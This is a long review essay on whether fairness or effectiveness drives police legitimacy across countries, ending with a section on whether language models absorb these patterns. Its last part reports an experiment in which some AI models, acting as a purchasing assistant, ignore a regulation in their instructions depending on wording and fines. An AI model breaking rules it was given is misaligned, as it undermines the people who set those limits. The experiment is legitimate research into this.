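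The tax study's effects are much larger than those of the Queensland script, but the comparison favors the tax study because its descriptions moved an authority from one extreme to the other on several qualities at once, which no roadside conversation can do. The participants were also students reporting their intentions about an imaginary business, with no money at stake. Nearly nine in ten studied economics or business administration, and their average age was 21. Taxpayers with real income and an accountant may behave differently.

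"Trust" in this experiment also covers more than fairness. Free advice and good service are useful to taxpayers, so someone who pays tax in return for them has an instrumental motive as well. Telling students that citizens trust the authorities also tells them what other people think, which may have influenced them regardless of how they felt about openness or respect. "Power" differs from police effectiveness because it is the chance that the authority will punish the person answering, whereas people who rate the police as effective are mostly thinking of crimes committed by others. The experiment therefore supports deterrence more directly than it supports the claim that people in Accra or Lahore help the police because the police catch thieves.

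The study's main contribution is its comparison between countries. Trust increased the intention to pay in all 44 countries, and the size of its effect differed clearly from the average in only four. Power increased it in 43, by amounts ranging from 0.70 points in India to 3.08 in Japan. If poverty or weak institutions made people respond more to results than to fair treatment, power would have had a larger effect in India than in Japan. Trust raised voluntary compliance in every country except Austria and Germany, by amounts ranging from 0.45 points in Pakistan and Slovenia to 1.82 in Iran. When trust was low, power reduced voluntary compliance in 13 countries and made no significant difference in the other 31.

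Some of this variation may come from how readily students believed the descriptions. Batrancea and colleagues checked this by asking students how powerful the authorities seemed. Reading the powerful version raised their ratings by 5.68 points in Germany but by only 1.17 in the United Arab Emirates. Students who don't believe that a tax office is powerful have no reason to fear it. The descriptions were randomly assigned but the students' countries were not, so the experiment can show that power had a weaker effect in one country than another, but not why.

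Pakistan was the only country where power had no significant effect on its own. The 320 students there, all in Lahore, were not significantly more willing to pay an untrusted authority that was good at catching evaders than one that was bad at it. Pakistan was also the only country where power worked better when the authority was trusted. This fits a place where people have often seen officials use their powers to extract bribes. But there were only about 80 students for each description, and an unusual result could appear by chance in one of 44 countries, so the finding needs to be repeated before anyone builds an explanation on it.

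## What the country studies share and why they differ

In the tax experiment, trust and enforcement both raised students' willingness to pay in almost all 44 countries. Results from surveys about the police are less consistent. The last two columns of the table show whether fairness or effectiveness was the stronger predictor, and a dash means the study did not compare them.

| Place | Respondents | Outcome measured | Stronger predictor of legitimacy | Stronger predictor of cooperation |
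|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2001 | 483 voters | Trust and obligation in one score; cooperation | Fairness | About equal, counting indirect effects |
| Accra, Ghana | 374 adults | Trust and obligation, which did not fit one score; cooperation | Unclear | Effectiveness |
| Ghanaian immigrants, United States | About 300 adults | Obligation; cooperation | Fairness | Effectiveness |
| South-west Nigeria | 600 adults, mostly university-educated | Obligation and shared values in one score | Effectiveness, weakly | — |
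| Lahore, Pakistan | 404 adults | Trust; obligation | Trust: effectiveness. Obligation: fairness, narrowly | — |
| South Africa | 3,183 adults | Alignment and obligation | Effectiveness at least nearly level with fairness | — |
| Sderot and other Israeli communities | Residents with and without a rocket threat | Legitimacy | Fairness in both | — |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Recent crime victims | Reporting the crime | — | Fairness |
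| Trinidad and Tobago | 2,969 residents | Legitimacy | Both in good neighbourhoods, effectiveness in risky ones | — |
| São Paulo, Brazil | 928 adults | Alignment | Fairness | — |
| A Chinese city | 929 adults | Obligation; cooperation | Effectiveness | Both, effectiveness mainly through legitimacy |
| Shanghai, China | Residents | Trust and obligation; cooperation | Fairness predicted both | Effectiveness |
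| Japan | 1,251 adults | Alignment; obligation; cooperation | Alignment: fairness. Obligation: effectiveness | Neither |
| 26 European countries | 52,041 people | Alignment; obligation | Fairness in most | — |
| Thirty countries, mostly European | National samples | Legitimacy; cooperation | Fairness | Fairness and legitimacy in most |

Fairness predicts legitimacy everywhere in the table except south-west Nigeria and the risky neighbourhoods of Trinidad and Tobago. The contribution of effectiveness varies far more. In São Paulo it added little once fairness was in the model, in the Chinese city it was the strongest predictor, and in Lahore it was the strongest predictor of trust and probably the second strongest of obligation.

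In the studies of Lahore, Japan and Ghanaian immigrants, whether fairness or results matter depends on which outcome is measured, even when the same people judge the same police. Calling Pakistan a country where results matter, or Japan one where fairness does, therefore describes only half of each study's findings.

Another weakness of the last column, unrelated to differences between countries, is that it mostly records what people say they would do. Roché and Oberwittler, in *Towards a broader view of police–citizen relations*, describe Juha Kääriäinen's research on Finnish crime victims. Trust in the police correlated with reporting for only one of three kinds of crime, and only weakly. Across European countries, trust and reporting rates were uncorrelated, and studies in the Netherlands and Germany found no relation or a negative one. People often have reasons for not reporting a theft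 that are unrelated to the police.

### What pooling the studies adds

Chan, Bradford and Stott (2023), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing*, gathered 123 studies with 200,966 respondents. They pooled 152 samples and found an average correlation of 0.41 between perceived fairness and legitimacy. The average fell to 0.35 when they added 16 hypothetical missing samples to adjust for journals being less likely to publish weak results. They did not pool results for effectiveness, so their analysis doesn't show whether fairness or effectiveness is the stronger predictor.

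The correlations for fairness cast some doubt on the idea that it matters less in the supposedly exceptional countries. The correlation was 0.40 in Sunshine and Tyler's 2002 survey of New York, 0.42 in South Africa, 0.38 in Japan, and 0.33 in each of Accra, Lahore and the Chinese city. With 374 or 404 respondents, the 0.07 gap between New York and the last three is within the margin of error. Correlations were lower in two Nigerian samples (0.07 and 0.14), a second sample from Ghana (0.09) and the Lahore survey about vigilantism (0.18). But the main surveys from Accra and Lahore suggest that if people there care more about results than New Yorkers do, they care about fairness too.

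The link between fairness and legitimacy was stronger in more developed countries. Chan and colleagues report a significance test for this (p = 0.013) but not the slope, so the size of the difference has to be estimated. The test implies that a country's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between samples. The margin of error around the average correlation of 0.41 indicates how much the samples vary. Combining the two gives an expected correlation of about 0.36 in a country one standard deviation below the average on the index, and about 0.45 in a country one standard deviation above it.

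That difference is modest, given that correlations across the samples run from −0.09 to 0.88. It is also approximate, because Chan and colleagues gave every study its country's latest score, although they accepted studies from 1990 onwards. Their index of democracy was not significantly related to the strength of the link (p = 0.152).

The spread within single countries is more striking. Four Brazilian samples gave correlations of 0.06, 0.43, 0.48 and 0.86 (the first three are of children and adolescents). The European Social Survey gives 0.13 for both Ukraine and Belgium, while other surveys of adults gave 0.47 in Ukraine and 0.49 in Belgium. Differences in the people interviewed and the questions asked can explain why two surveys of Belgians differ by this much, but national wealth, history and culture can't.

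The European Social Survey figures, which Chan and colleagues calculated from the raw data for 28 countries, are oddly low. They average only about 0.14, and Switzerland's is −0.02. Hough and colleagues used the same survey and found that fairness predicted obligation in every country they analysed, so the two teams probably combined the questions differently. Without those 28 samples, the pooled average would be roughly 0.46. Since most of the 28 countries are rich, their low figures may also make the difference due to development look smaller than it is.

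An earlier meta-analysis, by Walters and Bolger (2019), also covers compliance, the next step in Tyler's chain. It includes 64 studies and 95 samples from across criminal justice, including courts and prisons. Fairness predicted legitimacy, legitimacy predicted compliance, and fairness had a relatively weak direct link with compliance. When Walters and Bolger kept only the longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, the direct link was no longer significant, but the other two remained. Tyler's theory predicts this result if fair treatment affects compliance through legitimacy. The result is also a reason not to expect fair treatment to reduce crime where it doesn't change what people believe about the police.

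Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2021), in *Are We All Equally Persuaded by Procedural Justice?*, report that Walters and Bolger found that the country of a study made no difference to the link between fairness and legitimacy. This may not contradict Chan and colleagues, because the difference they later found is small enough to miss. If development explains 4 per cent of the variation, an analysis of 95 samples would detect it only about half the time, and fewer than 95 of Walters and Bolger's samples measured that link.

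### Whether fairness affects everyone alike

Criminologists call the claim that fairness matters equally to everyone the invariance thesis. Scott Wolfe and colleagues coined the name, and in 2016 they surveyed residents of the south-eastern United States to test whether any of ten characteristics of people and neighbourhoods changed the link between fairness and legitimacy. Only being a past victim of crime made a difference, with victims showing a stronger link between fairness and trust. None of the characteristics changed the link between fairness and obligation, and Wolfe and colleagues concluded that Tyler's account is a general theory. A similar study in Australia had largely similar results.

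Other studies disagree, often with each other as well. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith list several in which fairness mattered less to people who felt less attached to the majority. In one, the link between fairness and legitimacy was stronger among young Londoners who identified as being from the United Kingdom than among those who didn't. But in New York the link was stronger among African Americans and Hispanics than among whites. Muslims in Australia who felt stigmatised were also more responsive to fairness than those who didn't, perhaps because people who are unsure of their standing look harder for signs of it.

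All of these studies can find variation only between groups that the researcher recorded. If fairness matters a great deal to one man and not at all to his neighbour, and both are white, 40 and employed, a comparison of groups will miss the difference.

Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith instead looked for variation between individuals, using repeated surveys of the same people. One sample was 1,354 young people from Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, who had faced serious criminal charges or convictions. They were 14 to 18 at the first interview, and the analysis uses seven rounds of interviews. The other sample was 511 Australians who answered three surveys about the tax office. For each person, the model estimates whether legitimacy rises when they see the authority as fairer than they usually do.

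On average, people in both samples saw the authority as more legitimate at the times when they saw it as fairer. But the estimated relation was negative for 10.8 per cent of the young Americans and 11.3 per cent of the Australians. For at least another 11 per cent in each sample, it was more than twice as strong as the average.

These percentages probably understate the variation. This kind of model pulls each person's estimate towards the average, because a few interviews provide little information about one person. The model also estimates the true spread of individual effects. If those effects follow a bell curve, the estimated spread implies that the relation is negative for about 30 per cent of people in each sample.

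The researchers tested eight characteristics of the young Americans and seven of the Australians, and almost none explained why the link was stronger in some people than in others. The link was about 40 per cent weaker among Hispanic youths than among white youths, and it was stronger among youths with supportive adults in more parts of their lives. Each result appeared with only one of the two measures of fairness.

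The main measure for the young Americans was whether the police treat people differently by sex, age, race and neighbourhood, which is close to distributive fairness. When the researchers measured voice instead, with a single question, the average effect on legitimacy was less than half as large. So the finding may not carry over to respect or neutral decisions.

The two main conclusions about invariance are compatible because they concern different relationships. Chan and colleagues looked at the average link between fairness and legitimacy in different groups, which is fairly stable. Ethnicity, sex and democracy made no significant difference to it, and it was somewhat stronger among younger people than older ones, but only just significantly. They therefore consider their results more favourable to the invariance thesis than not. Roché and Oberwittler conclude that Tyler's theory can't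 claim to apply universally. Their conclusion concerns whether fairness outranks effectiveness and whether legitimacy leads to cooperation, and neither of those is stable. Individuals may also differ widely within groups that have the same average.

### Five ways to measure one belief

The samples within one country differ partly because researchers use the word "legitimacy" for different things. Jackson sorts the measures into five kinds:

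- one question about trust or confidence in the police, as in surveys of 28 African and 29 Asian countries
- one scale, of either obligation to obey (the Chinese city, the Ghanaian immigrants) or trust (a survey of mostly Jerusalem residents)
- one scale that combines obligation and trust, as in New York and the Queensland roadside trial
- two separate scales, one for obligation and the other for trust or normative alignment, as in Lahore, South Africa, Japan and the European survey
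- four scales, for fair process, fair outcomes, effectiveness and lawfulness, which is Tankebe's approach

Studies that measure legitimacy in different ways answer different questions. In the Chinese city, a finding that effectiveness leads to "legitimacy" is about a duty to obey, while in a survey that measured trust it is about trust. Four scales can't test whether effectiveness leads to legitimacy, because they already include effectiveness in its definition.

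Researchers don't agree on what to call the simplest measure. Jackson notes that they have used a question about how much people trust or are confident in the police to measure confidence in Belgium, China and Australia, trust in Hungary, and legitimacy in Turkey and Nigeria. A search for studies of legitimacy would find some of these and miss others that used the same question.

Even identical questions may lack measurement equivalence, meaning that they measure different things in different groups. To test for this, statisticians first fit a model in which one attitude underlies several answers, and let the strength of the link between the attitude and each question vary by group. They then require each question's link to be equally strong in every group. If the model fits much worse, the questions lack equivalence. Researchers need the questions to pass this test before comparing coefficients.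 Comparing national averages requires a stricter test, which also checks that people with the same attitude give the same answers.

Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith ran such a test on the young Americans, comparing the same people in successive interviews. They tested the five questions about police fairness that every respondent had answered in every round, and four passed. They had to analyze the fifth separately, which asked how much of their story the police let people tell. If its meaning can shift among the same Americans within three years, it could easily differ between São Paulo and Shanghai.

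Overlapping questions are a separate problem, and they can arise within a single survey. In Jackson's example, the survey of Muslims in London, one legitimacy question was whether respondents trusted the police to make decisions that are good for everyone when investigating terrorism, and one fairness question was whether the police consider people's views when deciding what to do.

In an invented example, ratings of fairness and effectiveness correlate at 0.5. A researcher first measures legitimacy with one clean question, which asks whether people should accept police decisions. The answers correlate at 0.35 with fairness and 0.45 with effectiveness. In a regression on both ratings, the standardized coefficient for fairness is its correlation with legitimacy minus the product of the other two correlations, all divided by one minus the squared correlation between the ratings. This is (0.35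 − 0.5 × 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.5²), or 0.17. The same calculation gives 0.37 for effectiveness.

The researcher then adds a second question to the scale and averages the two answers. One candidate is whether the police make decisions that are good for everyone, which correlates at 0.70 with fairness and 0.45 with effectiveness. Another is whether the police give people the help they need, which correlates at 0.45 with fairness and 0.70 with effectiveness. Each candidate correlates at 0.5 with the clean question.

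| Invented data: questions in the legitimacy scale | Coefficient for fairness | Coefficient for effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Should accept police decisions | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| The same, plus "decisions that are good for everyone" | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| The same, plus "the help they need" | 0.17 | 0.58 |

Opinions are the same in every row. With the clean question, the coefficient for effectiveness is about twice that for fairness. One added question reverses the ranking, and the other makes effectiveness look more than three times as important as fairness. Something like the second row probably happened in São Paulo, and something like the third in Lahore, though the size of the effect in each city is unknown.

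### Testing the explanations

No explanation fits every case in the table. The fairest test of each is which cases it gets wrong, since fitting Lahore is little evidence for an explanation made up to fit Lahore.

The threshold explanation implies that police effectiveness should matter most where the police are failing. It was the strongest predictor of trust in Lahore and of cooperation in Accra, and it mattered a good deal in South Africa. It was the only significant predictor in Trinidad's risky neighbourhoods, where people thought badly of the police. The link between fairness and legitimacy also strengthens slightly with development, which fits this explanation.

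The explanation does not fit Japan, where the police are competent yet effectiveness predicted obligation better than fairness did. Ghanaian immigrants put effectiveness first in deciding whether to cooperate with American officers, while São Paulo's residents put fairness far ahead, although fewer than half of them thought the police responded well to emergencies. Britain is a less striking counterexample. Jackson cites a British survey in which effectiveness predicted the duty to obey but not normative alignment, so people in a rich country with functioning police evidently still consider results when they say whether they should obey.

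The evidence better supports the weaker version of the idea, in which effectiveness counts for more where the police are bad but fairness need not count for less. The correlations of 0.33 in Accra and Lahore are consistent with that version.

Danger itself may change what people value. Evidence for this comes from Trinidad's risky neighbourhoods, and Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith mention a study by Michael Reisig and colleagues that found a weaker link between fairness and legitimacy in high-crime areas. South Africa would fit too. But people under rocket fire in Sderot cared about fairness as much as other Israelis did, and São Paulo is dangerous but doesn't fit either. The American victims in the survey by Wolfe and colleagues showed a stronger link between fairness and trust, while the danger explanation implies a weaker one. Danger also can't explain why effectiveness matters most for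 some outcomes in Japan, which has little crime.

Most of the evidence for danger also comes from places where people distrusted the police, and the threshold explanation covers those cases equally well.

**Group representation.** Fairness should matter most where people see the police as representing a group they belong to. The thirty-country study and the finding about young Londoners both support this directly. Oluwagbenga Akinlabi's study of Nigeria, as summarised by Roché and Oberwittler, also fits. Nigerians who saw the police as a colonial inheritance were less likely to see them as legitimate, and fairness did not predict legitimacy.

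The explanation fits the evidence on individuals less well. If it holds for them, the link between fairness and legitimacy should be stronger among people who identify more with the group. Chan and colleagues pooled 11 samples that tested this and found no such effect (−0.002), although nearly all of the samples were British or Australian. They did find that identification was an intermediate step, since people who saw the police as fair identified more with the group, and those who identified more saw the police as more legitimate. This route accounted for 0.08 of a total effect of about 0.51, so most of the influence of fairness went some other way.

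São Paulo is a second problem. Many residents fear its militarised police, so the police should not be convincing representatives of the community, yet fairness had its largest coefficient there. Overlapping questions may explain some of this, but probably not all.

Whether the police represent a group may also depend on how officers behave. Roché and Oberwittler compared adolescents in two French and two German cities. In the French cities, police had stopped 42 per cent of boys of Algerian origin and 20 per cent of boys from the majority. In the German cities, they had stopped 28 per cent of boys of Turkish origin and 29 per cent of native boys. Minority adolescents in France trusted the police considerably less than others did, while those in Germany trusted them almost as much as others did. France and Germany are neighbouring rich democracies, and the difference in trust apparently came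 from how their police behaved.

The table offers little evidence on whether authoritarian rule explains the differences, because China is the only clearly authoritarian state with more than one study. The explanation fits the Chinese city where effectiveness ranked first. It does not explain why fairness predicted trust and obligation in Shanghai, a pattern also found among Ghanaian immigrants in the United States, or why an explanation from an official made fictional authorities more legitimate to Chinese readers. The pooled studies also show no significant relation with democracy, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because few of them come from authoritarian countries. The strongest remaining point in its favour is that people in authoritarian countries may not say what they think, which no ranking can settle.

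Felt compulsion is a narrower explanation, covering only why obligation to obey so often fails to predict anything. It fits São Paulo, where more than half of those who said they had a duty to obey meant that they feared the consequences. It might fit Accra. It fails in Nigeria, where compulsion and legitimacy were unrelated, and in Lahore, where about nine in ten people denied having the duty. It also doesn't explain Japan, where obligation failed to predict cooperation although people have much less reason to fear officers.

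Compulsion can't explain why fairness matters more in some places and effectiveness in others, but it is a reason to distrust the answers to questions about obligation, since people may report a duty to obey when they feel forced to. Jackson recommends rewording these questions so that they clearly refer to free consent, which would be an easy improvement.

Differences in the questions the studies asked explain more of the table than anything else. They account for the splits within Lahore and within Japan, part of the contrast between Lahore and São Paulo, and the gap between the two Belgian correlations. They also explain why the Chinese city looks instrumental, because the study there measured legitimacy only as obligation, which effectiveness also predicts in Britain and Japan.

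But differences in measurement don't explain all the variation in results. Jackson names a handful of surveys that measured legitimacy and its possible sources in the same way. In the United States, Britain and most of Europe, fairness predicted both alignment and obligation more strongly than effectiveness did. In Japan this was true only for alignment, and in South Africa effectiveness was on balance the stronger predictor. Wording also can't explain why results differed between neighbourhoods in Trinidad, because they were all part of one survey. The likeliest sources of the real differences that remain are the quality of the police and what people expect from them.

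In Japan, neither the fairness nor the effectiveness of the police predicted willingness to help them, according to Roché and Oberwittler. This may also be a matter of measurement, since neither would predict willingness if nearly everyone gave the same answer.

### Why culture explains least

National culture is the least specified explanation, and people turn to it when the others fail. Under the threshold explanation, the weight of fairness and effectiveness depends on police competence, which is measurable, so a researcher can test the explanation in a new country. "Culture" usually means whatever is left over, so it can be made to fit conflicting results. If effectiveness matters most for obligation in both Japan and China, one can say that East Asians respect results. If obligation in Shanghai then turns out to be tied to fairness, one can say that Shanghai is unusual.

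Where the cultural claim is more precise, there is often a rival explanation. Tsushima and Hamai suggested that a duty to obey the police doesn't translate well into Japanese society. The criminologist Mai Sato, in research that Roché and Oberwittler describe, offers an institutional explanation for why legitimacy isn't linked to cooperation in Japan. Neighbourhood officers may be courteous, but corruption and illegal methods of securing convictions may outweigh the courtesy. No survey has tested her idea, but it is better specified than the cultural explanation because researchers could ask people about convictions and corruption.

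The police have low legitimacy in Nigeria, but Nigerians generally accept a duty to obey the law. Roché and Oberwittler report that only 7 per cent of Nigerians in the Afrobarometer survey disagreed that people must obey the law, about half the share in neighbouring Benin. A culture of disregard for authority is therefore a poor explanation for the police's low legitimacy.

Immigrants could help to separate culture from institutions, because they grew up in one country and now deal with the police of another. Newcomers to Europe and North America often trust the police more than one would expect. Researchers think they are comparing officers with those in their home countries, which is a judgement about institutions. For cooperation, the Ghanaian immigrants put effectiveness first, which fits a cultural explanation, but for obligation they resembled Americans, which does not.

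A proper cultural explanation would name a value, such as deference to elders or officials, and measure it in individuals. It would predict that people who hold the value more strongly give less weight to fairness, in every country where some people hold it and others don't. Birney's survey in China measured traditional values and found that they predicted trust in leaders at every level of government, more consistently than elections or growth did. But her basic regression treats those values as one more source of trust and doesn't test whether people who hold them care less about procedure.

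## Whether language models learn these differences from human text

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of human writing. If people more readily accept the decisions of an authority that treats them fairly, their news reports, court judgments and online arguments may reflect this. A model trained on that writing might then respond differently to fair and unfair authorities, without anyone intending it. Because the importance of police effectiveness varies so much between countries, the model might also have learned one society's pattern.

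This inference has five steps, and each could fail:

1. People respond to fairness and results in a regular way.
2. Their writing records it.
3. Training on that writing reproduces it in the model.
4. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant leaves it in place.
5. It affects what the model does as well as what it says.

The country studies find almost everywhere that people see fairer authorities as more legitimate. They offer much weaker evidence that people also obey fairer authorities more, so a model that copied people perfectly might obey a fair authority only slightly more than an unfair one.

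Training text also includes criminology. A model trained on Tyler's books and the articles about them can explain why people obey the law, but this knowledge about people doesn't show how the model will behave when an authority gives it an order. If a researcher describes a respectful officer and asks whether residents would cooperate, the model may just repeat the theory. Experiments that avoid the theory's vocabulary, or that record what a model does, are therefore better evidence than its answers to questions about policing.

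### What people write about the police

The second step has the least evidence. Survey researchers try to interview a cross-section of the public, but people decide for themselves whether to write about the police. Those who have had a bad encounter have more reason to write about it than those whose burglary report went smoothly.

Some research on American media suggests that this could tilt the record towards fairness. *Digital Blue* (Dohmen, 2025), a master's thesis on how people and language models write about police officers, describes a study by Succar and colleagues in which Twitter users wrote more negatively about the police when the media reported more police brutality. Coverage of local crime had no clear effect. Those posts would contain many examples linking unfair treatment to distrust and few linking crime to distrust for a model to train on, whatever a survey of the same public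 showed. Television drama errs in the other direction, because fictional detectives solve far more crimes than real ones. That exaggerates how effective the police are, but it need not show how much people care about effectiveness.

The written record is probably worse where people are careful about what they say. Many Chinese respondents seem to overstate their support for the authorities in interviews, and published text is subject to censorship. A model trained on Chinese writing would learn what people publish, which may differ from what they tell an interviewer and from what they think.

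### Whose version a model would learn

Most evidence suggests that language models express values closest to those of rich, Western and English-speaking societies. Wang (2026) reviews several such studies in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*. In one, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with survey data on values from 107 countries and territories, and found that the models' default answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling a model which country to answer for brought its answers closer to the survey data for most countries but didn't remove the errors. Wang attributes the bias partly to developers' choices and partly to training data that draws unevenly on languages and regions.

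*Beyond WEIRD* (2025) found a similar gap with simulated survey respondents. Their answers tended to correlate more strongly with those of real Americans than with those of people in the non-WEIRD countries studied (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). In all three countries, the simulated respondents were also more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones.

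The language of a conversation may have little effect on the values a model expresses. Powdthavee, whose own experiments appear below, cites research by Haslett and colleagues (2025) on leading models, including Chinese ones. Even when prompted in Mandarin, the models expressed values closer to those of Western populations than to those of Chinese people. Asking a model to answer as a Chinese person made little difference.

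The link between fairness and legitimacy is somewhat stronger in more developed countries, and seems strongest where most people regard the police as fair and inclusive. Models that take their picture of authority mainly from such societies might learn this stronger version of the link. English-language criminology, which developed around Tyler's American findings, would add to this bias. The bias should be small, because the link differs only modestly between more and less developed countries. The importance of effectiveness varies far more, so a model with an American outlook would probably misjudge Lahore mainly by giving too little weight to results.

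But a model can make a different mistake when asked about Lahore. Powdthavee cites studies by Tao and colleagues and by Zewail and colleagues (2026), which found that models overestimate the moral concern of Western populations and underestimate that of others. A model might therefore give its own "Western" answer when asked whether an officer deserves obedience, yet describe Pakistanis as caring only about results. That description would also be wrong, because fairness mattered in Lahore too.

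Wang's own experiment shows how coarse the information about countries can be. Wang gave two small models from 2024, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, the characteristics of real respondents to the latest available round of the European Social Survey and had the models answer in their place. The data covered 30 countries and 42 questions, some of them on trust in institutions. When the models received only sex, age and birth year, the simulated country averages had essentially no correlation with the real ones (a median of −0.03 across questions). Adding the name of the country raised the median to 0.52. Adding details such as education, income and political views did not consistently improve the results.

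So the models had learned something about how countries differ, which supports the third step. But averaging the neighbouring countries' real answers estimated a country's level more accurately than any version of the simulation did. The models could also barely predict which individuals within a country would give which answer.

That failure matters here because a regression coefficient for fairness depends on differences between individuals. A model may have learned that Danes trust their police more than Russians do without learning that Danes who think officers are respectful feel more obliged to obey them. Wang didn't test for the second pattern, since the profiles listed people's characteristics but not their opinions of officers. Wang cites Bisbee and colleagues (2024), who found that coefficients from simulated respondents diverged from those in human data. *Answering the persona,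 not the person* (2026) describes a review of 25 studies that found good matches for some outcomes and distorted groups or cultural errors for others.

### Nine languages and a roadside bribe

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested something close to the middle steps of the inference, though he did not study police fairness. He reasoned that people who live with corrupt or unreliable officials learn to work around them, and that their language comes to reflect a more forgiving view of bribery or tax evasion. If a model learns this view in training, it should judge the same bribe more leniently in Bengali than in Danish.

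He used nine languages: Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Bengali. He assigned each a score from Transparency International's 2024 index of perceived corruption, where a higher score means a cleaner public sector. The scores ranged from 89 for Danish to 23 for Bengali. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3. Their developers released them between 2024 and September 2025 and have since released newer ones, so the results may not hold for current models.

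Each model read short stories and rated what the character did from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable). For each story, Powdthavee averaged the ratings within each language and used the standard deviation of the nine averages to measure how much the ratings differed between languages. He preregistered both studies, filing his predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data.

Study 1 supported none of the five hypotheses. Fifteen of its stories involved institutions and openly described their failings, and nine were private dilemmas, such as whether to lie to a friend. Ratings diverged between languages no more on the institutional stories (0.188) than on the private dilemmas (0.200), and language explained less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in all the ratings.

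Powdthavee suspected that the assistant training had hidden a real difference. Developers train models to respond consistently to subjects such as corruption, so a story that openly describes a corrupt official might trigger the same answer in every language. In Study 2 he therefore added an ambiguous version of each institutional story. In both versions of one story, an officer stops a driver who is sure he did nothing wrong, the officer offers to settle the matter for a small payment, and the driver pays. In the explicit version, contesting the charge is costly and rarely succeeds, while in the ambiguous version some challenges succeed, others fail, and it is unclear how this one would go.

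The table gives the main results of Study 2. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers usually require it to be below .05.

| Comparison | Size | p |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous stories diverge more than explicit ones (main preregistered test) | 0.37 standard deviations | .086 |
| Ambiguous stories diverge more than private dilemmas | 1.11 standard deviations | .007 |
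| Explicit stories diverge more than private dilemmas | 0.60 standard deviations | .142 |
| Divergence on ambiguous stories follows differences in institutions, nine languages | r = .158 | .206 |
| The same, without Chinese | r = .517 | .033 |

The last two rows compare pairs of languages. Powdthavee asked whether two languages diverged more when their speakers' countries were further apart on indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom.

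Powdthavee concludes that languages do carry traces of institutional experience and that assistant training can suppress them, but the evidence is too weak to establish this. The main test was not statistically significant, and the link with real institutions appeared only after he removed Chinese, a decision he made after seeing the results. He had reasons, including the finding that models lean Western even in Mandarin and evidence of political censorship in Chinese models. But dropping whichever of the nine languages fits worst will always raise the correlation. He treats the result without Chinese as a hypothesis for a new study to test.

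The significant comparison with private dilemmas also has a problem. His published figures for each ambiguous story average to a divergence of 0.180, slightly lower than the 0.200 for the private dilemmas in Study 1. The ambiguous stories stand out in Study 2 because the private dilemmas diverged by only about 0.10 in that study, judging by the published effect sizes. The selection of stories or the versions of the models may explain why the private dilemmas diverged half as much as in Study 1.

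Translation may also have contributed. GPT-4o wrote two versions of each explicit story and private dilemma in every language, a direct translation and a more natural one, but each ambiguous story had only the direct translation. An odd word choice in one translation can shift that language's rating, and averaging two versions tends to dilute the effect. The ambiguous stories could therefore diverge more even if the models had learned nothing about institutions.

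Powdthavee's plan also specified a correction for testing several hypotheses, but he used another statistical approach instead. The result with p = .007 would remain significant after a simple correction for three tests, but the one with p = .033 would not. He also reports that, across all nine languages, the link with institutions was significantly stronger for ambiguous stories than for explicit ones (p = .036). That calculation overstates the certainty because it treats the 36 pairs of languages as independent, though each language appears in eight of them.

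The traffic stop is the closest the study comes to policing, and the models' judgments of it diverged more than for any other ambiguous story (0.341, against 0.252 for its explicit version). In the stories about officials who demand payment, the models judged paying as less acceptable in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali, as Powdthavee predicted. He had no ratings from people who speak these languages, so it is unknown whether Bengali speakers would judge the driver as the models did. English and Swahili are also each spoken in several countries with very different institutions, so one score per language is a rough guide.

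Suppression remains a guess because every model in the study had already been through assistant training. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after that training. The results for DeepSeek, the only Chinese model of the six, are a hint that developers' choices matter. In Mandarin, it was stricter than four Western models about institutional stories but not about private dilemmas. In English, it was only marginally stricter about institutional stories. Powdthavee attributes this to political content moderation. If he is right, the fourth step can fail for reasons that have little to do with what ordinary people wrote.

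### How models respond to authority

No published study appears to have given a language model a police-legitimacy questionnaire. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) lists many other surveys that researchers have given to models, including election studies from Germany and Canada, the American General Social Survey, the European Social Survey and a survey of Russian elites. The nearest match is Dohmen's thesis, which gave the same four open-ended prompts to people, GPT-4 and Gemini. On trust in the police and their authority, the models often wrote more critically than the people did. Dohmen thinks the models may be reproducing biases in their training text, which would fit the Twitter findings. But the thesis doesn't show whether unfairness or ineffectiveness drew the criticism.

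Experiments on obedience bear more directly on the fifth step. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set out to test Tyler's account on models, along with deterrence and the theory that laws work by signalling social norms. They had twelve models play Penny, a company's purchasing assistant, in a simulated workplace chat where an employee wanted toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. Penny's instructions included a state regulation about certified suppliers. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the fine, and counted a model as complying if it recommended a certified supplier.

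The table shows the percentage of answers that complied for four of the twelve models. The researchers repeated each condition 25 times, so a single figure can be off by about ten points in either direction.

| Model | Rule as a command, no fine mentioned | Rule as a command, small and unlikely fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned | Rule described as optional, large and likely fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
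| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 18 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 | 27 |

Across all combinations of wording and fine, compliance ranged from 43.5 per cent for the least compliant model to 89.5 per cent for the most. Okamoto and colleagues say that Tyler's account fits the models that followed the rule however it was worded, and that deterrence fits those that weighed the fine against the price.

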